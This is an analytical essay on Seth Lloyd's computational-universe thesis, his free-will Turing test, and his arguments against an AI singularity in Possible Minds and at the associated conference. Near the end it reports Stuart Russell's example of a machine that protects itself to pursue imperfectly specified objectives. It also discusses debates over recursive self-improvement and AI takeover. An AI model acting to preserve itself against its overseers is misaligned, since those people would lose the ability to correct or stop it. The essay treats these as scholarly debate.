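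The totals are an upper limit on what all the matter in the universe could have computed since the big bang, and a lower limit on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe in full. Lloyd considered both interpretations uncontroversial, but added a "more controversial" one, that the universe has actually performed 10¹²⁰ operations. This interpretation counts one operation every time some part of the universe changes as much as a quantum gate would change it. Lloyd left open whether that definition is reasonable for the universe as a whole. In *The Computational Universe*, a talk on the website Edge, Lloyd (2002) said that famous scientists had sent him "hate mail" about the paper.

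In the same talk, Lloyd said that Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles every couple of years, "has to end in about 600 years", because by then computers would need all the matter and energy in the universe. The 2002 paper's figures give nearly the same answer. Lloyd estimated that all the world's computers had performed at most 10³¹ operations in the previous two years. Getting from there to 10¹²⁰ takes 296 doublings, or about 590 years. An online biography titled *Seth Lloyd* misreports him as saying that a computer could simulate the whole universe in 600 years if Moore's law held. He was giving an upper limit on how long the growth could last, not a forecast. In the 2000 paper he had called even 250 more years of it "highly unlikely".

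### The argument of *Programming the Universe*

Lloyd's book, *Programming the Universe* (2006), turned the controversial reading into its main thesis. The argument has four steps:

1. Every physical system registers information. A proton's spin can be up or down, which is one bit.
2. When physical systems change, they process that information. When two atoms collide, the bits that describe their motion flip.
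3. A quantum computer can efficiently simulate any system with local interactions, by the 1996 theorem, and the known laws of physics are local.
4. A universe that is "observationally indistinguishable from a quantum computer" is therefore a quantum computer.

Reviewers tended to take this as a metaphor. In Technology Review's *Q&A* (2006), Lloyd insisted that it was "factually the case", and said that people who build quantum computers are "hacking into the universe". The interviewer pointed out that scientists in every era have compared the universe to their most complicated machine, as Newton did with the clock. Lloyd put the charge more bluntly, saying that he believes in a quantum-computing universe because he builds quantum computers, and called it unfair. Even if that were why he believes it, his thesis could still be true.

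The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse had already published a paper on a computing universe in 1967. Jürgen Schmidhuber, in a review also titled *The Computational Universe*, thought Lloyd was exaggerating when he wrote of a "new paradigm", but credited him with the focus on quantum computing. Zuse and Edward Fredkin had imagined the universe as a classical cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell updates by a fixed rule based on its own state and its neighbours' states. In *The Universe as Quantum Computer*, Lloyd (2013) ruled out such a model because no local classical system can reproduce the correlations between entangled particles.

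### Does everything compute?

Physicists accept the first two steps if "information" means the number of distinguishable states and "processing" means any change among them. Under these definitions, however, every physical system processes information. The psychologist Steven Pinker raised this objection in a discussion with Lloyd, published with Lloyd (2006) in Edge's *Quantum Monkeys*. Pinker argued that information in a computer, like the DNA that specifies a protein, stands for something and its processing serves a goal, but that neither is true of the states of elementary particles. Lloyd replied that Claude Shannon had founded information theory by separating the quantity of information from its meaning, and that one can separate processing from purpose in the same way. When Pinker asked whether the thesis was true only by definition, Lloyd said that it could be called circular, but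 that he would just call it true.

The physicist Anthony Leggett later asked Lloyd on a panel what kind of process would not count as a computer. Sean Carroll reports in *Is the Universe a Computer?* (2008) that Lloyd merely said, "Yeah, good question." Horsman, Stepney and colleagues made the objection precise in *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), arguing that if every physical process is a computation, the word "computation" has no content. They held that computing requires a way to represent a mathematical problem in a physical system. A laptop's user encodes a sum as voltages, lets the circuit run and decodes the result, but nobody does this with the universe as a whole.

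Lloyd gave a better answer to the biologist Martin Nowak in the Edge discussion. A universal computer can be programmed to carry out any computation, and not everything qualifies. Nowak asked about a box of ideal gas, and Lloyd said that it typically does not qualify, because chaotic collisions quickly scramble the information in its molecules. So the thesis has content when it means that the laws of physics permit universal computation, which the existence of laptops already proves.

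The cosmologist Alan Guth told Lloyd that he did not see how calling the universe a computer differed from saying that mathematics can describe it. Lloyd replied that a universe could obey mathematical laws too simple to support universal computation, but conceded that almost any nonlinear interaction is enough to support it. Guth said that, if so, we learn very little about the universe by calling it a computer.

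### From simulation to identity

The simulation theorem does not show that everything a computer can simulate is itself a computer. Forty trapped ions can reproduce the amplitudes of forty spins in a magnet, but only under a code that pairs states of the ions with states of the spins. An experimenter can still easily tell the ions from the magnet.

Lloyd's best defence is that nobody can step outside the universe to compare it with a simulation. Observers inside a perfect simulation would see what observers in the original see. This supports the claim that no observation could distinguish a description in terms of qubits from one in terms of particles, but it gives no reason to prefer qubits. Lloyd grants as much in the book when he calls the universe "nothing but elementary particles" and, just as truly, nothing but qubits. His argument establishes that the two descriptions are equivalent,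 but he chooses to treat that equivalence as an identity.

### Why random programs produce order

Lloyd describes the universe as a computer because he thinks it explains why the universe is complex. The known laws of physics are short and the early universe was nearly uniform, yet the universe now contains things as complex as orchids. Chance alone could not plausibly have produced them. Lloyd told Technology Review that if every particle had been a monkey typing at the greatest possible speed since time began, the longest stretch of *Hamlet* they produced would be about one line.

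Lloyd instead has the monkeys type into a computer that runs whatever they type as a program. The chance of typing a particular string of *n* bits at random is 2⁻ⁿ, so the chance of typing the first million binary digits of π directly is 2⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. If a program of 1,000 bits can calculate them, the chance of typing that program is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is larger by a factor of 2⁹⁹⁹'⁰⁰⁰. Random typing is therefore more likely to produce anything that has a short program, including many intricate patterns. In Lloyd's account, quantum fluctuations play the role of the monkeys. In the early universe, for example, they made some regions slightly denser than others, and the denser regions grew into galaxies.

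The improvement is enormous, but 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ is still only about 10⁻³⁰¹. Even if each of the universe's 10¹²⁰ operations were a fresh attempt, any particular program longer than about 400 bits would be unlikely to turn up. The explanation therefore works only if interesting order comes from very short programs. Some of it does. For example, Rule 30, a cellular automaton that produces an endless irregular pattern from a single black cell, takes eight bits to specify on a machine built to run such rules. However, a program's length depends on the machine, and Lloyd does not derive the relevant length from the laws of physics in his argument.

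The novelist and mathematician Rudy Rucker liked the book but thought it did not need quantum chance. In *Review of Seth Lloyd, Programming the Universe*, Rucker (2006) observed that ordinary computer simulations generate rich structure from pseudorandom numbers, which a fixed rule produces. The definition of complexity that Lloyd preferred in the Edge discussion supports Rucker. It was Charles Bennett's logical depth, by which a thing is complex if it takes a long computation to produce from a simple program. A deterministic program can produce such things, so Lloyd's claim that the universe would be "featureless and bare" without quantum mechanics does not follow, though quantum chance may well have seeded the real universe.

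### What it adds to physics

The physicist and writer David Lindley read Lloyd's book "with mounting skepticism". In *The Cosmic Computer*, he asked whether Lloyd was offering an explanation or merely a new description. He doubted that the informational approach could lead to new physics, since one might have to understand the physics first to work out how the information evolves. He also wanted to know how this particular universe, with its planets and life, came about, and not just any complex universe.

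The galaxy example supports Lindley's point. Cosmologists already explain galaxies by quantum fluctuations and gravity, and calling gravity a computer changes none of their predictions. The computational account offers a useful general reason to expect some kind of order, but Lloyd did not claim that it explains the details. When the physicist Lee Smolin asked how mere bit-flipping gives rise to meaning and goals, Lloyd said that his argument "by no means solves that question".

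A new theory derived from the computational picture would be a stronger answer to Lindley. Rucker noted that the book sketches a seemingly promising way to derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, from quantum computation. Physicists still have not agreed on this or any other theory of quantum gravity.

That gap also affects the third step of the argument. Lloyd wrote in 2013 that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate gravity if the correct theory involves local interactions between quantized variables. The argument also requires a smallest length, so that a finite region holds a finite amount of information. Many physicists expect one at the Planck scale, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, but no experiment has confirmed it.

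Smolin suggested that in one type of quantum gravity theory, there might be no finite procedure for checking that the probabilities in a quantum state add up to 1. Lloyd replied that a computer can fit a theory's description without being able to test whether the theory is correct. His reply defends the idea that the universe processes information, but a quantum computer that simulates the universe still needs instructions it can carry out. If the correct theory of gravity did not provide them, the 1996 theorem would not apply.

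## How Lloyd came to write about AI, and what he argued

Lloyd made his best-known statements on artificial intelligence (AI) for projects run by John Brockman, a New York literary agent. Brockman founded the Reality Club in 1981 with help from Heinz Pagels, Lloyd's doctoral supervisor. Its members met in restaurants, lofts and museums to present their work and have it challenged. In 1996 the club went online as Edge, a website that later published many of Lloyd's talks.

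Brockman has given two accounts of how he came to know Lloyd. In Edge (2004), he said he never met Lloyd while Pagels was alive, though Pagels had described him as brilliant and, in effect, unemployable. But in a draft of the 2019 book *Possible Minds*, he recalled visiting both men in Aspen in the summer of 1988, two weeks before Pagels died. A committee of the US House of Representatives released the draft, which is online as Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025).

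Brockman also seems to have become Lloyd's agent. According to The Verge Today, Lloyd's book agent connected him with Jeffrey Epstein in 2004, and MIT Technology Review says the two men met at a dinner Brockman ran. At the same dinner, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, asked Lloyd about searching a future quantum internet. Two years earlier, he had spoken at an Edge event alongside Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects machines to overtake human intelligence.

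### A Turing test for free will

Lloyd approached machine minds through the question of free will. He wrote *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd 2012), which Epstein helped to fund, for the centenary of Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science. In it he left open whether people have free will and asked why they feel that they do. He argued that quantum chance does not explain the feeling, because someone who settles a choice by tossing a coin has not made the choice themselves. His explanation was that decision-makers generally cannot know what they will decide until they have decided it, even if physics fixes the outcome in advance.

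The proof adapts a standard argument from computer science. Suppose a program could always predict, within a time limit, the yes-or-no answer that any decision-maker would reach within the same limit. Someone could then build a decision-maker that runs the program on itself and does the opposite of what the program predicts. The prediction would be wrong, so no such program can exist. Any method that always gives the right answer must sometimes take longer than the decision.

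This result concerns the worst case. Lloyd also wrote that predicting people's decisions takes, on average, at least as much computing as making them, but the proof does not show this. One of his own examples suggests otherwise. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, he would study the menu at length, feeling that anything was possible, while his wife knew he would order the chile rellenos.

Lloyd's test consists of four questions that a person or machine answers about itself:

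1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I decide by a process that a computer could in principle simulate?
3. Can I model, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anything that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. A smartphone's operating system could pass if its programmers let it answer such questions, since it already allocates memory to its own operations as well as to apps. Lloyd stressed that passing does not require consciousness. He also noted that someone could cheat by wiring a trivial device to answer "yes, yes, yes, no", so an outsider cannot tell what a machine believes from its answers alone.

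### "Shallow learning" and *Possible Minds*

Lloyd turned to the AI of his day when he answered Edge's annual question for 2015, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* In his reply, *Shallow Learning*, he worried mainly about companies that gather personal data. He estimated that they were using about 10¹⁸ operations per second, or one smartphone's worth of computing for every person on Earth, largely to work out what people might buy.

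Lloyd was unimpressed by deep learning, which trains many-layered networks of simple units on large amounts of data. He called it "informationally broad" but "conceptually shallow". In the 1980s such networks had struggled to tell a scrawled 7 from a scrawled 5, and researchers said they needed bigger computers and millions of examples instead of thousands. Lloyd acknowledged that they had been right, but the machines had only learned to do something people could already do.

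In the spring of 2016, Brockman read *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950) by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener and found its warnings about machines prescient. That September, he began a new series of discussions about AI in Washington, Connecticut. He commissioned 25 essays for the collection *Possible Minds* (2019), which opens with Lloyd's "Wrong, but More Relevant Than Ever". Slate published an adaptation in February 2019, titled "Norbert Wiener's Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever".

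### What Wiener got right and wrong

Wiener founded cybernetics, the theory of control and communication through feedback in machines and living things. In a feedback loop, a sensor measures the state of a system, a controller compares it with a target and acts to close the gap, and the sensor measures again. If a heating and cooling system closes half the gap every minute, a room that starts 8 degrees too cold will be 4, then 2, then 1 degree too cold. If the system overreacts and changes the temperature by two and a half times the gap, the room will go from 8 degrees too cold to 12 too hot and then 18 too cold. Wiener saw organisms, brains and societies as networks of such loops that stay stable only while the loops work.

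Lloyd thought Wiener's main insight, that information governs how complex systems behave, was so widely accepted by 2019 that it sounded prosaic. During the Second World War, Wiener had worked on aiming anti-aircraft guns by extrapolating an aircraft's path, taking its pilot's habits into account, and so had shown that a machine could predict human behaviour. He also brought Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts to MIT, where they worked on the artificial neural networks that led to deep learning. In the draft in Epstein Exposed, Lloyd also credits Wiener with foreseeing that automation would raise productivity and put many people out of work.

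Wiener's technological forecasts were less successful. He expected computers to fall in price only from hundreds of thousands of dollars to tens of thousands, and chess programs to look two or three moves ahead. He thought artificial limbs controlled by nerve signals were imminent, but they were still at an early stage seventy years later. Lloyd judged the attempt to extend cybernetics to law, language and society "an almost unequivocal failure".

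Lloyd also argued that Wiener's emphasis on control kept him from imagining bottom-up innovation. The blogger who reposted the Slate article suspected that Lloyd had misunderstood what Wiener meant by "control". This suspicion has some merit, because a feedback loop needs nobody in charge and many interlocking loops can organize themselves.

Near the end of the draft, Lloyd guessed that Wiener would see machine intelligence as evolving alongside human intelligence rather than as a threat. This does not fit well with the opening pages, where Lloyd reports Wiener's fear that people would hand control of society to an AI that would then wreak havoc.

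### The case against a singularity

Lloyd used Wiener's failed forecasts to introduce the technological singularity, a supposed future point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they surpass human abilities. He traced the idea to John von Neumann, the mathematician and computer pioneer, who proposed it in the 1950s, prompted partly by conversations with Wiener. Kurzweil revived it in 2005. Lloyd advised taking it "with a grain of salt" and gave several reasons.

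Lloyd's simplest reason for doubting the singularity was that exponential growth always ends, as an atomic explosion does when it runs out of fuel. Processor speeds had levelled off at a few gigahertz because faster chips would melt, and transistors had become so small that electrons leaked through them. But to produce a singularity, growth only has to last until machines can take over their own improvement, and Lloyd thought that computers would probably match the brain's raw processing power before Moore's law ended. Companies can also add computing power by buying more chips, even if the chips stop improving.

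Lloyd next argued that raw power does not make software sophisticated. He wrote that Microsoft Word had peaked in 1995 and had been getting worse ever since as features were added. He also asked the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio whether computers would soon emulate the human brain, and Poggio replied, "Not a chance." The comparison with Word is weak because people write a word processor's features by hand, whereas a neural network acquires its abilities in training, and a faster computer can train a larger network on more data. Lloyd's own example of handwritten digits had shown this four years earlier.

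He also argued that machines learn slowly, from many examples and often from teachers, so that education is "as hard and slow for computers as it is for teenagers". This was already doubtful in 2019. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and overtook one of the strongest existing programs after about four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. Even when training takes months, engineers can copy the result onto other machines in minutes, while every teenager has to learn from the beginning.

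Lloyd expected human and machine skills to remain complementary, and wrote that the world's best chess players were people working with computers. That had been true in 2005, when two amateurs with three computers won a tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. Players in top-level correspondence chess are allowed to consult programs, and nearly all their games end in draws.

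His most memorable evidence was that robots "still can't tie their own shoes", let alone tidy a room. He added that the best cleaning robot in 1997 was a Roomba that squeaked when it got stuck under the couch, although the Roomba did not go on sale until 2002. Robots have since tied shoelaces and tidied rooms. *ALOHA Unleashed* (Zhao, Tompson, Driess and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-armed robot trained to tie shoelaces, and in 2025 the company Physical Intelligence demonstrated robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not been trained in. Neither system was fully reliable. The shoelace robot did learn much as Lloyd said machines learn, from thousands of demonstrations by people operating its arms.

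The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had warned against this kind of argument in a comment included in Edge's *The Possible Minds Conference*, where he wrote that statements about what AI "cannot do" were out of date almost as soon as people made them. Dexterity is also a poor test of whether a singularity is possible, because a program does not need it to write a better program.

### "Communal Intelligence"

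The conference took place in Morris, Connecticut, after the book came out. Brockman modelled it on the Macy conferences, where Wiener and others had developed cybernetics. In his talk, "Communal Intelligence", Lloyd argued that people owe their power less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them think together. He expected AI to become part of this shared intelligence, as books had. Writing and printing had made some feats of memory unnecessary, he said, and he now remembered how to search for a fact instead of the fact itself.

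He again predicted that there would be no singularity, this time with numbers. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between its neurons, each carrying about 100 signals per second. That makes 10¹⁷ operations per second, and Lloyd thought computers would probably reach that speed, with about 10¹⁵ bits of memory, within "the next half century or so".

By that count, one computer had already done so. In 2019 Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second and had more than 10¹⁶ bits of memory. The comparison is rough, because a signal at a synapse is not the same as an arithmetic operation, but Lloyd's forecast relies on it. Summit supports his view that raw power is not enough, since nobody had software that would make it think like a person.

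Lloyd called the fear that a malign AI would take over society "silly". He said such a system might be possible in "centuries", which left plenty of time to make it safe. He did not explain how he arrived at that estimate. He also drew a lesson from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, whose creature turns violent after people treat it as less than human, and said being kind to AIs would go "a long way in the right direction".

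Kindness may help if a machine resents being mistreated. But in *Possible Minds*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a machine that protects itself in order to achieve objectives that people have specified imperfectly. Such a machine could do harm without any resentment, so kindness does not address this danger.

Lloyd was more worried about the people who control AI. Companies were using it to spy on their customers and sell them things they did not need, and he mocked advertisements for products he had already bought. The political scientist Robert Axelrod replied that these might be more effective than they seemed, because someone who has bought a product often knows others thinking of buying it. Lloyd was more afraid that a government such as China's would demand the companies' data. He said the result could be "much worse than 1984", George Orwell's novel about a surveillance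 state.

### Chalmers's objection

After the talk, the philosopher David Chalmers put the main argument for a singularity to Lloyd. Once machines match human ability in a wide range of areas, they will also match it in making AI. Machines slightly better than people will then make AI slightly better than people can, and therefore better than themselves. Their successors will do the same, until they reach superintelligence.

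Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics, replied that growth can level off. Suppose the first generation of machines improves on human ability by 10 points, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every generation is better than the last, but the total gain never reaches 20. If each gain is larger than the one before, there is no such ceiling. Chalmers's argument does not show which will happen.

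Wilczek suspected that progress would be slow on some problems because of the conjecture that P does not equal NP. If the conjecture is true, some problems have solutions that are easy to check, but no efficient method can solve those problems in every case. That would limit human researchers as well as machines, and an AI could outdo those researchers without solving every hard problem.

Chalmers answered that a singularity did not have to be inevitable to be interesting, and that even a 10 percent chance would matter. This is a good reply to Wilczek, who had shown only that growth might stop. Lloyd's essay has a similar gap, because doubts about whether something will happen do not show that its probability is negligible.

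Danny Hillis, who had designed a pioneering parallel computer, objected that intelligence has many dimensions, and that a system could be extremely clever and still be unable to make another clever machine. Chalmers replied that abilities tend to be correlated, so if one grows quickly, others will tend to follow. He added that even if they did not, rapid growth in the ability to create AI would be enough to sustain that line of development.

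Lloyd pointed out that intelligence cannot grow to infinity because physics limits how much computing matter can do. But he had earlier estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations per second, 10²³ times his figure for the brain. He thought practical machines would be limited to the energies of ordinary chemistry, but he gave no figure to show that this would keep them near human level.

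His better example was human population growth. He said that when people also benefit from interacting with one another, growth includes a term proportional to the square of the population. If that term dominates, each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first doubling took 100 years, the next three would take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the population would become infinite within 200 years. Lloyd estimated that this would happen in about 2070. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, who had edited the proceedings of the Macy conferences, and two colleagues had calculated that it would happen on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed with a little over eight billion people alive, because birth rates fell, which shows that a trend pointing to a singularity can stop well short of one.

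### AI in AI research

Lloyd's essay is least useful on computers that rapidly improve themselves, the issue that matters most to Chalmers. He wrote that machine learning pointed in "the opposite direction". By the time of the talk, he accepted that neural networks were beginning to design programming systems, and said that this was "happening already".

He expected no rapid self-improvement because machines, like people, learn from examples and teachers. But people who learned that way invented AI, so a machine that learns like a person could still design a better one. The psychologist Alison Gopnik remarked in the same discussion that people already create intelligences that surpass their own, by raising children, and that nobody finds this sinister. A human generation takes decades, however, and Chalmers's argument does not limit machines to that pace.
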